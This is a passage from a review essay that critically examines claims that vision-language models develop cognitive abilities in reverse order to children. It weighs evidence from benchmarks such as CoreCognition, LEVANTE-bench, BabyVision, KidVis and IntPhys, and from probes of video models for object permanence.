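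In the earlier version of the paper, which used different questions and a different scoring rule, GPT-4o still scored highest on the formal stage and lowest on the middle stage. That version gave credit only for questions a model got right in every rotation, which probably worked against the formal stage because its questions have more options. GPT-4o averaged 62 percent on the first stage, 46 percent on the middle stage and 71 percent on the formal stage.

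### Are the late abilities really late?

The reversal depends more on which stage each ability is assigned to than on how the abilities are scored. Two of the three abilities assigned to the formal stage, intentionality and tool use, fit it poorly.

Li and colleagues illustrate intentionality understanding with the example of seeing someone reach for a cup and realising that they want to drink. Infants can do something similar. In a 1998 study by the psychologist Amanda Woodward, infants repeatedly watched a hand reach for one of two toys. The toys then switched places. Six-month-olds looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy than when it reached for the same toy in its new position, which suggests that they understood the reach as directed at a particular toy.

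Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), whose work Li and colleagues cite, showed ten-month-olds a cartoon character that made more effort to reach one goal than another. The infants expected the character to choose the goal it had worked harder to reach.

Tool use also starts early. Piaget described children between 12 and 18 months old using a stick to pull in a toy they couldn't reach, and he placed this in the sensorimotor stage.

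The defence of the published order is that older children understand intentions and use tools in more sophisticated ways. Li and colleagues describe the formal stage as one in which children extend earlier abilities to abstract domains and combine them to solve complex tasks. That is reasonable as psychology, but the example questions on their poster don't seem to require such sophistication. One shows a person at a fish tank and asks whether the person is trying to swim at home or clean the tank. Another asks which of several objects would help find socks under a bed. A child younger than eleven could probably answer both.

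Moving the two abilities to the sensorimotor stage leaves mechanical reasoning as the only ability at the formal stage. The next table shows how far models are from the human average at each stage, in percentage points, before and after the move.

| | Sensorimotor | Concrete operational | Formal operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, published stages | −13 | −29 | −1 |
| GPT-4o, after the move | −8 | −29 | −10 |
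| Average of 23 models, published stages | −22 | −35 | −11 |
| Average of 23 models, after the move | −17 | −35 | −20 |
| o1, published stages | −14 | −15 | +3 |
| o1, after the move | −8 | −15 | −3 |
| GPT-5, published stages | −7 | −2 | +2 |
| GPT-5, after the move | −3 | −2 | −4 |

After the move, the average model loses its advantage on the late abilities. It scores 67 percent on the early abilities and 68 on mechanical reasoning, while people score 85 and 88. GPT-5's small reversal also disappears, but some of the reversal remains in o1 and in Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is unusually good at mechanical reasoning. The number of models that score higher on the late abilities than on the sensorimotor ones falls from 22 of 23 under the published stages to 15.

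Infants have expectations about falling and colliding objects long before school, so intuitive physics could also count as an early ability. Moving it there makes little difference to the average model, which then trails people by about 20 points at both the early and late ends of the ordering.

This exercise shows that the reversal depends heavily on where we place two abilities that models do very well on. It can't show that models develop in the normal order, because one ability is too little evidence for judging a whole stage.

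A few specific weaknesses don't depend on the stages. The 23 models averaged 43 percent on permanence, compared with 40 for guessing and 88 for people. They averaged 56 percent on intuitive physics, compared with 92 for people, and did worse than guessing on perspective-taking. By any account, permanence develops in infancy, and nearly all the models did badly on the questions about it. But they were close to people on boundary, which develops just as early, so the age at which people acquire an ability is a poor guide to whether models struggle with it.

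### What hard questions measure

The ages at which children develop these abilities come from particular tasks, such as the drawbridge experiment for object permanence, not from the deliberately harder questions in CoreCognition.

The human scores suggest where the added difficulty comes from. People got 12 percent of the permanence questions wrong, although every healthy adult knows that a ball under a cup still exists. They must have lost track of the ball, misread a question or stopped paying attention. A model also faces these unrelated demands, so a low score need not mean that it lacks an infant's understanding of permanence.

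Easy questions can also make models look more capable than they are. A boundary question on the poster asks for the shape of a pillow and offers rectangle, circle and star. Answering it takes little more than recognising a shape, which models learn well from captioned photographs. Boundary is the models' best score among the early abilities, but some of their near-human performance may be due to questions like this one. That makes the score as hard to interpret as their worst early score.

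The questions are about equally hard for adults at all three stages, but they may not be for a VLM. People can follow a moving cup with almost no effort but may have to think about how a pulley works. A model trained on text and captioned images has a lot of text about pulleys in its training data, but no comparable practice at following cups.

The balance also doesn't link the questions to developmental ages. Babies couldn't pass questions that adults get wrong one time in eight, so a model that fails them isn't necessarily below a baby's level. To support a claim about development, researchers would have to test the questions on children to find the age at which they can answer each one.

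### What correlations between models can show

The stronger version of the theory concerns how abilities depend on each other. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025) argues that language models lack robust and general abilities because they lack the core knowledge that people's complex skills depend on. The evidence from CoreCognition seems mixed, because permanence correlates weakly with most of the later abilities in the benchmark but strongly with results on public benchmarks.

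Measurement error explains some of the weak correlations. If a test is unreliable, its correlation with anything else shrinks:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

A test's reliability is the share of the differences in scores that would show up again if the test were repeated. Suppose permanence and mechanical reasoning truly correlate at 0.8, but the permanence test has a reliability of only 0.3 and the mechanical one 0.9. The observed correlation would be 0.8 × √(0.3 × 0.9), or about 0.42. Low reliability is a realistic concern for permanence because most models score near chance. For models that accept only a single image, the permanence test also uses fewer than ten questions, and Li and colleagues warn that this subset can't assess the ability properly.

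Noise can't be the whole explanation, because it should weaken the correlation with public benchmarks just as much. Both results fit a simple statistical model in which every score reflects a model's general quality plus something specific to the test, and no ability depends on any other. The correlation between two scores is then the product of their correlations with general quality. If permanence correlates with general quality at 0.7 and tool use at 0.5 (most leading models are near the ceiling on tool use, so their scores barely differ), the two correlate with each other at only 0.35. A large public benchmark that mixes many skills might correlate with general quality at 0.95, and so with permanence at 0.67. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce both reported patterns without any ability depending on another, so the two findings are compatible and neither is evidence about dependence.

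The correlations also changed between versions of the paper. In the earlier version, permanence, continuity and boundary correlated strongly with each other, which Li and colleagues took as agreement with research on people. In the published version, they report that the early stages lack such clusters. The questions, the scoring rule and some of the models had also changed. A result that varies with these choices is weak evidence of how knowledge is organised inside a model.

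Even with perfect measurements, correlations would only describe how models differ from each other, which does not settle whether one ability depends on another within a model. All adults understand object permanence, so the small differences in their scores on a cup game may be unrelated to their skill at mathematics. That would not mean children could learn mathematics without ever grasping that objects persist.

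Testing whether one ability depends on another requires changing the second in a model and measuring the effect on the first. In *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues fine-tuned existing VLMs on intuitive physics and causal reasoning, and performance improved in whichever domain the training covered. The same method could test whether mechanical reasoning depends on permanence. If it does, fine-tuning on permanence alone should improve mechanical reasoning more than the same amount of fine-tuning on an unrelated visual task does.

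## How do models compare with children who take the same tests?

CoreCognition bases its developmental order on a textbook sequence of stages because it has no scores from children. In three benchmarks from 2026, children answered some or all of the questions given to the models. LEVANTE-bench has scores from 1,547 children, BabyVision from 80, and KidVis from three.

### Six tasks for schoolchildren

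LEVANTE (the Learning Variability Network Exchange) is an international project that offers researchers free tests of children's thinking and collects the results in a shared database. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compares VLMs with children on six of these tests. The children were 5 to 12 years old and gave 309,108 answers in total. Of these children, 1,020 took the tests at school in Colombia, 339 at home in Germany and 188 in a laboratory in Canada. Psychologists had already checked that the tests measure children's abilities reliably, which had not been done for earlier benchmarks of this kind.

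All six tests are multiple choice:

- **Vocabulary:** match a word to one of four pictures.
- **Sentence understanding:** match a sentence to one of four pictures.
- **Maths:** identify and compare numbers, calculate, and solve fraction problems.
- **Theory of mind:** say what the people in a short story believe or feel.
- **Matrix reasoning:** find the missing picture in a three-by-three pattern.
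- **Mental rotation:** decide which of two shapes is a rotated copy of a third, when the other is its mirror image.

The team tested 19 open models, with 256 million to 38 billion parameters, and three proprietary ones: GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model answered every question at least ten times, with the options in varying order.

Larger models were generally more accurate. They did well on vocabulary, sentences and maths but badly on matrix reasoning and mental rotation. On mental rotation, every model was roughly at chance level. Hints, worked examples and step-by-step instructions did not reliably raise mental rotation scores above chance in preliminary tests on smaller models. Three models fine-tuned for spatial reasoning each scored 59 percent, which is what a model gets by always choosing the same position.

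The limit on answer length may explain part of this. The proprietary models could write at most 2,048 tokens per answer and the open ones 1,024, which may have cut short the reasoning that a rotation puzzle needs. Tan and colleagues also point to specialised vision networks that solve mental rotation well, so the failure is not inherent in computer vision.

### An order of difficulty from children's answers

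LEVANTE chooses questions to suit each child, so a strong child and a weak child may both get 70 percent right on very different questions. To put them on one scale, the project uses a statistical model that gives each child an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ:

P(correct) = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

A child whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73 percent, and one unit less lowers it to 27 percent. The project also adds a minimum chance to account for guessing, so even a very weak child has a one in four chance of getting a four-option question right.

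With these values, Tan and colleagues could estimate how each child would have done on every question, including those the child never saw. The estimates rank the questions by difficulty based on children's answers rather than a theory of stages. This ranking approximates an order of development, because older children are generally more able and so the difficult questions are mostly ones that children learn to answer later. If models developed in reverse, they would do worst on the questions children find easiest, and model and child performance would be negatively correlated.

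### Do models find hard what children find hard?

Across the six tasks, models' results correlated positively with children's, and the correlation was stronger for larger and more accurate models. A general reversal would produce the opposite pattern. But even the proprietary models agreed with children less well than one random half of the children agreed with the other half, mainly because models were unusually good at vocabulary and unusually bad at mental rotation. With only six tasks, one or two odd results can change the correlation a lot.

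Within each task, Tan and colleagues correlated how difficult individual questions were for models with how difficult they were for children. The correlations were mostly positive but small, and slightly higher for larger models. The models' overall performance limited some of these correlations. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every maths question in the analysis correctly every time, so their scores had no variation to correlate with the children's. On mental rotation, the models were close to guessing, so the differences between questions were mostly random.

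Some differences are clearer when the tasks are split by type of question. In maths, children struggled with multiplication and fractions, while models had the most trouble counting objects in a picture. This is a small reversal, because children learn to count years before they learn fractions. But counting also depends most on seeing the picture accurately, whereas a fraction problem is just arithmetic once the model has read the numbers.

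The theory-of-mind questions were about what was really true in the story, what someone felt, and what someone mistakenly believed. Children found some of these types harder than others, while models found them about equally hard. In mental rotation, children did better with flat shapes and models did better with solid ones, though the models' scores were so close to chance that their difference is doubtful. In sentence understanding, children and models had trouble with the same types of question.

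These results are evidence against a general reversal between the ages of 5 and 12. The models were good at matching words to pictures, which the youngest children can do, and weak at abstract visual patterns, which are hard for many older children. The study can't settle the claim about infancy, because it had no children under five and no tests of object permanence or conservation.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

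Two test-takers can find a question equally hard and still choose different wrong answers. Tan and colleagues therefore compared how often children and models chose each option, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ dᵢ × ln(dᵢ / mᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the share of children who chose option i, and mᵢ is the share of the model's runs in which it chose that option. The result is zero when the shares match for every option and grows as the differences get larger. The team calculated it separately for children at different ability levels.

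In maths, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models were most similar to the least able children, who were often younger, and larger models were more similar to more able children. This pattern did not appear in vocabulary or matrix reasoning, where the match depended more on the particular model.

The formula itself produces some of the pattern in which small models resemble younger children and large models resemble older ones. Suppose 10 percent of children choose a certain wrong picture. If a model chooses it in one run out of ten, this option adds nothing to the divergence. If the model never chooses it, mᵢ would be zero, so the team replaced zeros with 10⁻¹². The option then adds 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 10⁻¹²), or about 2.5. A model that guesses evenly among four options gets a total of only 1.4 against children who all answer correctly.

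A model that answers correctly in all ten runs will look very different from weak children, whose answers vary, and much more like strong ones. That pattern follows from the model's accuracy and is little evidence of whether it makes childlike mistakes. Researchers would have to compare only the wrong answers to test that.

These comparisons also don't track a model as it learns. Tan and colleagues note that they would need the intermediate versions saved during training to do that, and that no major VLM family has released them.

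### BabyVision: puzzles for the eye

Chen and colleagues based their phrase "inverted profile of competence" on the BabyVision benchmark. They started with textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, collected about 4,000 similar pictures from the internet, and ended up with 388 questions of 22 types. Two experts had to agree on every answer. About two thirds of the questions are not multiple choice, so guessing adds little to a score. The proprietary models ran at their highest reasoning setting. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each of the four domains.

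| Domain | Example | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained discrimination | Find the one figure that differs | 92.3 | 53.7 | 27.3 | 14.3 |
| Visual tracking | Follow a line through a tangle | 94.6 | 43.4 | 34.9 | 13.7 |
| Spatial perception | Count the blocks in a stack | 94.7 | 46.2 | 35.2 | 12.8 |
| Pattern recognition | Continue a sequence of shapes | 97.8 | 53.9 | 54.9 | 17.0 |
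| All questions | | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 | 14.2 |

(The published table has Gemini's scores for discrimination and spatial perception the wrong way round. The scores for the individual question types give the order shown here.)

Most models scored below the average 3-year-old on the 20 questions given to children. Only Gemini 3 Pro consistently scored above the 3-year-olds, and it trailed the 6-year-olds by about 20 points. The children were 3, 6, 10 and 12 years old, with twenty in each age group, all from the same school. They had one 45-minute lesson to answer the questions, which covered fewer than one per question type. Sixteen adults with university degrees answered the full set of 388.

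The test has only twenty questions, so a 20-point difference is four questions. A model that can answer half of all such questions would typically score about 11 points above or below 50%, depending on which twenty it got. This makes the comparison with particular ages rough, but the gap between models and adults on the full benchmark is far too large to be chance.

Chen and colleagues also write that even 3-year-olds solve these tasks effortlessly, but their results contradict this. If Gemini 3 Pro beat the 3-year-olds and was still 20 points behind the 6-year-olds, the 3-year-olds averaged less than about 80 percent. Some question types, such as planning a route on a metro map or working out how a flat pattern folds into a cube, are clearly for school-age children. Even adults got only 78 percent of the cube questions right. A low score on BabyVision means that a model is worse than schoolchildren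 at visual puzzles, but it doesn't show whether the model knows what infants know.

### How a model loses a line

One BabyVision question shows a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core. A winding line leads from each to one of three coloured bins, and the lines cross. The cup's line ends at the blue bin, the newspaper's at the yellow and the apple core's at the green. Gemini 3 Pro got the newspaper right but swapped the other two.

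The model's written reasoning starts at the dot beside the cup and follows the line to the left, down the outer edge, along the bottom and up to the green bin. At a crossing, the model switches from the cup's line to another one, and everything it writes after that describes the wrong line, even though the description sounds careful. A person looking at the picture stays on the right line because it continues smoothly through the crossing, whereas a phrase like "continues down" can fit both lines.

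Chen and colleagues call this the verbalization bottleneck. They think models turn pictures into something like language before reasoning, and lose whatever language can't express, such as the exact curve of a line. The term is loose, because a VLM's image encoder produces vectors, not sentences, but the steps the model writes down must be in words.

A training experiment partly supports this explanation. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers on 1,400 similar questions. Its overall score rose from 13.1 to 17.9 percent, but its tracking score fell from 10.8 to 9.6 percent. They argue that this kind of training mainly improves written reasoning, which helps little with following a line. The drop amounts to about one question, so it is safer to conclude only that tracking did not improve.

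### Drawing the answer

People often solve a maze by running a pencil through it, so Chen and colleagues made a second version, BabyVision-Gen, with 280 questions of 21 types. Image-generating models mark their answers on the picture, for example by circling the odd one out or drawing the route. A language model graded each drawing by comparing it with a correct solution, and it agreed with annotators on 96 percent of the drawings they also graded.

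Google's Nano Banana Pro got 18.3 percent right, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 got 9.8 and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit got 4.8. None of them solved a maze or traced a tangled line correctly, though drawing should have helped most on these questions if words were the only obstacle. Drawing is therefore not yet a way around the problem. These results don't settle whether words are the only obstacle, because the image generators are different models from the ones that answered in text, and drawing a precise line over a picture is a separate skill.

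### KidVis and the claim that size does not help

*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on ten types of task, with fifty questions per type. The tasks include reading clocks, counting the legs of an unusual animal, finding the numbers from 1 to 16 in a scrambled grid, fitting jigsaw pieces and following a path. Children aged six and seven averaged 95.3 percent. GPT-5 averaged 67.3 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.5 percent, while the best open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged 38.6 percent.

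The baseline comes from three children. Their results show that a 6-year-old can do the tasks, but the sample is too small to show how much children differ or what a typical child of that age would score.

Wang and colleagues group the tasks into six visual abilities. Tracking was again among the weakest, at 48 percent for GPT-5. GPT-5 scored highest on "visual memory", at 82 percent, but the label is misleading. The tasks behind that score are counting body parts, recognising incomplete objects and completing patterns, all with the picture in view.

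Their most ambitious claim is a "Scaling Law Paradox", meaning that larger models do not see better. The evidence comes from three families of open models:

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Average score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 4 / 8 / 30 | 34.3 / 38.6 / 36.3 |
| InternVL3.5 | 4 / 8 / 14 / 38 | 31.7 / 30.3 / 34.1 / 33.8 |
| LLaVA-Next | 8 / 72 / 110 | 23.8 / 30.1 / 29.8 |

The improvements are small, but the supposed declines are even smaller, at most about two points, which is well within the random error of a 500-question test. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model is also a poor example of a larger model, because its mixture-of-experts design uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the 8-billion model uses. The weakest models in the study score around 25 percent, which is probably the guessing rate, and model families that stay this close to guessing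 are a poor test of the effect of size.

Larger models generally did better on the other two benchmarks. On LEVANTE-bench, accuracy rose with size on most tasks, with mental rotation as the clear exception. On BabyVision, the gains were slow. The reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL scored 14.6 percent with 4 billion parameters, 13.1 with 8 billion, 17.4 with 32 billion and 22.2 with 235 billion. Models have also improved for reasons other than size, since GPT-5 scored 27 points higher than GPT-4o on KidVis.

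### Failing to see and failing to understand

A model can fail a question about a picture because it doesn't perceive the picture accurately or because it lacks the concept the question asks about. BabyVision and KidVis mostly measure perception. In the bin puzzle, for example, nothing falls, collides or disappears, so a model that understood physical objects perfectly could still fail by losing track of the line at a crossing.

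Block counting is a borderline case. Test-takers have to infer that hidden blocks are holding up the visible ones, and Chen and colleagues cite poor scores on this task as a sign of missing object permanence. Adults got every question right, while Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the leading models, got 20.5 percent. But a model that understands that hidden blocks exist may still miscount the visible ones or misjudge the depth of the stack, and the score alone can't separate these possibilities. Perceptual error is a plausible explanation, because models also had trouble counting objects in LEVANTE-bench, where no physical concept is involved.

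When KidVis showed models a picture of a cat with five legs, they often answered that it had four. This error is almost the opposite of a missing concept, because the models' correct general knowledge of cats overrode the picture. Wang and colleagues describe it as a bias towards concepts over perception.

The two benchmarks therefore support only part of the claim that VLMs develop in reverse order. They provide good evidence that the VLMs of 2025 were much worse than children at certain visual tasks, but very little evidence that those models lacked an infant's physical intuitions.

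### How far the gap has closed since January

The visual weakness has also shrunk quickly. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published BabyVision scores for five newer models in the model card for its Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*), and the news site ProPakistani reprinted the comparison. The table compares those scores with January's, in percent.

| Developer | January, without tools | July, with Python |
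|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5: 14.2 | Claude Opus 4.8: 81.2; Claude Fable 5: 90.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 34.4 | GPT-5.5: 83.6; GPT-5.6 Sol: 88.9 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 49.7 | no score listed |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi-VL-A3B, a small model: 12.4 | Kimi K3: 85.7 |

The best model score in January was 44 points below the adults' 94.1 percent, and the best in July was less than four points below it. Models appear to have closed about nine tenths of the gap in six months. The latest models may have closed more. Moonshot AI released a further trained version of K3 in October, and the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports gains in every domain.

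The comparison isn't equal, however, because the newer models could use Python to enlarge part of a picture, compare two figures pixel by pixel, or follow a line through a crossing. The January models had only their own vision. According to Moonshot's figures, Python doubled Claude Fable 5's score on ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual questions, from 23 to 46 percent, but added only about four or five points on three easier tests, so its effect on BabyVision is hard to estimate. The BabyVision questions have also been public since January, so some of them may have entered the newer models' training data.

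Other tests suggest that the progress is real but incomplete. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, an independent comparison from June 2026, found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many of its image problems, while Google's Gemini models could not. On PerceptionBench, another visual test in Moonshot's table, the best of the same five models scored just under 60 percent without tools. We also can't tell from the July scores which age group the new models match, because the children answered only twenty of the questions.

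The inverted profile came from Gemini 3 Pro scoring far lower on BabyVision than on MMMU, a college-level test. Moonshot also lists scores on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, again for models using Python. Four of the five models scored higher on BabyVision than on MMMU-Pro. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 90.5 percent on BabyVision and 86.5 percent on MMMU-Pro. With Python, most of these leading models no longer have the inverted profile on this pair of tests.

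## Can models keep track of objects they no longer see?

Several research groups have used video versions of the violation-of-expectation method to test directly whether models have the expectation that infants showed in the drawbridge experiment. Some of the models are VLMs, and others are video prediction models, which have no language and learn by filling in missing parts of videos.

### Asking a question or measuring an error

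Researchers can ask a VLM where a hidden object is, as in the cup games, or whether the event in a clip is possible. A video prediction model can't answer questions, so researchers measure how much its predictions differ from what the video shows next.

IntPhys, a benchmark of short computer-generated clips, can be used with both methods. A typical item has four clips. In two of them, a ball rolls behind a screen and either comes out on the other side, which is possible, or never does, which is impossible. In the other two, no ball goes behind the screen, and either nothing comes out, which is possible, or a ball does, which is impossible. Each ending is possible in one clip and impossible in another, so a model has to connect the end of the clip with the beginning and can't succeed just by preferring clips that end with a ball.

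Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested both kinds of model on matched pairs of clips. They showed each VLM the two clips, told it that exactly one broke the laws of physics, and asked which. They gave a video prediction model a few frames, had it predict the next ones, and calculated its error:

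S = Σ |pᵢ − aᵢ|

Here pᵢ are the numbers the model predicted for the coming frames, and aᵢ are the numbers for the actual frames. The team repeated this calculation starting from every second frame of the clip and averaged the results. The model got a pair right if its average error was higher on the impossible clip.

Suppose the ball has just gone behind the screen. A model that has learned that objects persist will predict frames in which the ball comes out again, so its error will be low if it does and higher if it doesn't. Researchers call this error "surprise", but it only measures how wrong the prediction was. Like looking time, it is indirect evidence of an expectation.

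The differences are small. On the permanence items, the average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible clips and 0.56 for possible ones. Surprise varied more than that from clip to clip, because some scenes are harder to predict than others. Comparing two clips that differ only in the critical event removes most of this variation, so pairs are easier to judge than single clips.

### V-JEPA's success on IntPhys

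The team mainly tested V-JEPA, a video prediction model from Meta, where most of them work. Its encoder, like the one in a VLM, turns small pieces of video into lists of numbers called features. During training, the developers hide large blocks of each video, and a second network, the predictor, predicts the features of the hidden blocks from the rest of the video. For comparison, the team also tested VideoMAEv2, which learns in a similar way but predicts pixels instead of features. The VLMs were Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024.

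V-JEPA identified the impossible clip in 98 percent of IntPhys pairs. VideoMAEv2 and the two VLMs did only slightly better than untrained networks. Untrained networks are a useful baseline because they can sometimes beat the 50 percent expected from guessing by picking up accidental visual differences between the clips.

The table shows V-JEPA's accuracy on three benchmarks, in percent. The permanence scores come from a smaller version of the model.

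| Benchmark | Videos | V-JEPA, all items | Smaller V-JEPA, permanence | Untrained, permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Simulated | 98 | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| GRASP | Simulated | 66 | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| InfLevel-lab | Filmed | 62 | 72.1 | 52.5 |

Garrido and colleagues conclude that a model can learn intuitive physics through a general method, without developers building in core knowledge. Even a version trained on 128 hours of unique video got more than 70 percent of pairs right for every property in IntPhys. This is good evidence about what machines can learn, but it doesn't show that infants learn the same way. The evidence also covers only part of intuitive physics, because the smaller V-JEPA was not significantly better than untrained networks at detecting violations of solidity or impossible collisions.

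The comparison with VLMs is not quite fair, because V-JEPA got credit for tiny differences in error, while the VLMs had to name the right clip. In 10 to 15 percent of cases, Gemini 1.5 Pro replied that both clips were plausible or otherwise declined to choose, and the team counted these responses as errors. For Qwen2-VL, the team also examined the probabilities behind its answers. These were often close to 50 percent for each clip, so this more sensitive measure did not reveal any hidden ability either.

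On the benchmarks other than IntPhys, the team showed V-JEPA whichever number of frames before each prediction gave the best score for each property, and fewer frames tended to work better. They suggest that predicting far ahead while the ball is still in view may be easier for the model than remembering a ball that has gone out of sight. If so, V-JEPA could pass many items without representing the ball while it is hidden.

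### IntPhys 2: harder scenes and weaker results

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) replaces the simple scenes with photorealistic ones and hides objects for longer. Sometimes an obstacle hides the object, and sometimes the camera moves away and comes back. The benchmark has 1,416 clips of about ten seconds each and tests four principles: permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability (objects keep their shape and structure).

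Three people judged each clip, and the human answer is their majority vote. The VLMs also judged one clip at a time, but the video prediction models' scores appear to come from comparing pairs of clips, which is easier. The table gives accuracy in percent, and random guessing would score 50.

| | Kind | All four principles | Permanence, fixed camera | Permanence, moving camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
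| People | | 96.4 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | VLM | 55.6 | 64.4 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o | VLM | 53.8 | 59.6 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | VLM | 52.3 | 53.9 | 54.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Video prediction | 57.5 | 59.6 | 57.4 |
| V-JEPA | Video prediction | 53.8 | 63.5 | 67.7 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Video prediction | 53.8 | 63.5 | 50.0 |

Even these scores overstate the models' ability. Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run for each column. The fixed-camera permanence set seems to have only about a hundred clips, so the best of twelve runs of pure guessing would average about 58 percent, almost as high as GPT-4o's score. The team also ran each model once on a separate set of 344 clips. Gemini 2.5 Flash and V-JEPA 2 both scored about 56 percent, while people scored 92 percent.

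V-JEPA scored 98 percent on IntPhys but only about 54 percent on IntPhys 2. Bordes and colleagues say one likely reason is that IntPhys 2 demands more short-term memory. On the longer clips, most of the VLMs did worse when they received more frames. The VLMs' scores also changed a lot with the wording of the question.

These VLMs are from 2024 and 2025. Other VLMs from that period did little better on the question-and-answer part of *WorldBench* (2026), which tests physical understanding more broadly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each got about half the questions right, only slightly better than chance, according to the paper.

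### How far can a model get without memory?

Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, scored slightly higher on IntPhys 2 than V-JEPA 2 by using four image encoders that had never trained on video. As a video plays, the numbers an encoder produces for each frame trace a path. The team measured how irregular each path was and counted the clip with the more irregular path in each pair as the impossible one. Individually, the encoders were right on 59 to 62 percent of pairs, compared with 57.5 percent for V-JEPA 2.

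An image encoder processes each frame separately, so it has no memory of objects that are now hidden. A model can therefore score around 60 percent on this benchmark without object permanence.

The team also reports that the four encoders combined scored 93.3 percent, close to the human score. According to the paper, the combined method follows whichever encoder is most confident, but it is hard to see how this could raise the score above 90 percent when each encoder alone scores about 60. If the calculation instead counted a pair as correct whenever at least one encoder was right, four encoders guessing by coin toss would score 94 percent.

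A comparison with human brain activity is more informative. The team used recordings from adults who had watched objects go behind a screen. One signal in these recordings grows with the number of objects a person is keeping in mind. This signal stayed high while the objects were hidden, but the measure from the image encoder fell almost to zero and recovered only when something visible happened. Internò and colleagues describe their method as a correlate of physical plausibility and do not claim that the encoders represent physics.

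### What probes find in video generators

A model may hold information that doesn't show in its answers. Researchers look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) probed three video generators, WAN, CogVideoX and LTX. These generators start with random noise and remove it step by step until a video remains. The team ran the process backwards, from an existing clip to noise, and recorded the activations along the way. They trained probes to label clips as possible or impossible, using 60 percent of the data, and tested them on the other 40 percent.

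Averaged across IntPhys and InfLevel, the probes classified 81.3 percent of clips correctly for WAN and 71.4 percent for a version of V-JEPA 2. These scores are for single clips, so they can't be compared directly with V-JEPA's 98 percent on pairs. Probes on the compressed video that the generators take as input stayed at 50 percent, so the generators' own processing made impossible clips distinguishable from possible ones. On IntPhys 2, however, all the models' scores fell to between roughly 55 and 68 percent, and the generators were no longer ahead overall.

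A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can tell possible clips from impossible ones using the model's activations. Unlike surprise scores, though, a probe has to be trained on labeled clips. Its success depends partly on those labels, because they determine which of the many differences in the activations it detects.

A probe that detects impossible clips doesn't necessarily detect a hidden ball, either. These generators process all the frames of a clip together, so they can compare the frames before the ball disappears with those after it should have returned, without representing the ball in between. A direct test of permanence would have to check whether the model represents the ball while it is hidden.

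Probes also do not show whether the model uses the information. Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time while WAN generated videos, and measured how much less plausible the results became. Noise in the early layers reduced plausibility the most, even though the probes worked best on later layers. But the team judged plausibility with the same kind of probe, so this is not an independent test.

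Liu and Chen (2026), in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, tested more directly whether models use information about object permanence, but in much simpler models that receive the positions of objects instead of video. The models predicted eight frames of data from the previous eight. Liu and Chen found a pattern in the activations associated with permanence, suppressed it, and checked whether the predictions got worse. Suppressing the pattern affected predictions when an object was hard to follow because it was hidden. However, comparisons with control interventions, such as suppressing random patterns, gave mixed results, so the effect may not be specific to permanence.

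### Following a visible object and representing a hidden one

*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, October 2026) examines what V-JEPA 2 predicts while an object is out of sight. A model can track a visible ball from its position in each new frame, but once the ball is hidden, the model has to rely on earlier frames.

Xie and Alanwar's test, which they call a belief probe, uses two versions of a computer-generated scene in which a ball moves along a row. At a certain moment, the ball continues in one version and vanishes in the other. From that moment on, they remove the strip containing the ball's path from the model's input. Everything outside the strip is identical in both versions, so the remaining input doesn't show which one is playing.

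V-JEPA 2's predictor then fills in the features of the missing strip. The researchers compare its prediction with the encoder's features for the complete version with the ball and for the one without it:

e = (distance to "absent" − distance to "present") / distance between "absent" and "present"

If e is positive, the prediction is closer to the version with the ball, and the scene counts as "present". The table shows the percentage of "present" results in sixty scenes with one version of V-JEPA 2. The control scenes never contained a ball, so any "present" result in them is an error.

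| Seconds since the ball was visible | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92 | 0 | 18 | 3 |
| Control for the moving ball | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Stationary ball | 100 | 83 | 63 | 52 |
| Control for the stationary ball | 67 | 23 | 7 | 0 |

The moving ball disappeared from most predictions within 0.3 seconds, and it disappeared just as quickly with two other sizes of the model. The stationary ball lasted longer, but copying the last visible frame would have done better and would have given a "present" result in 97 or 98 percent of scenes on average.

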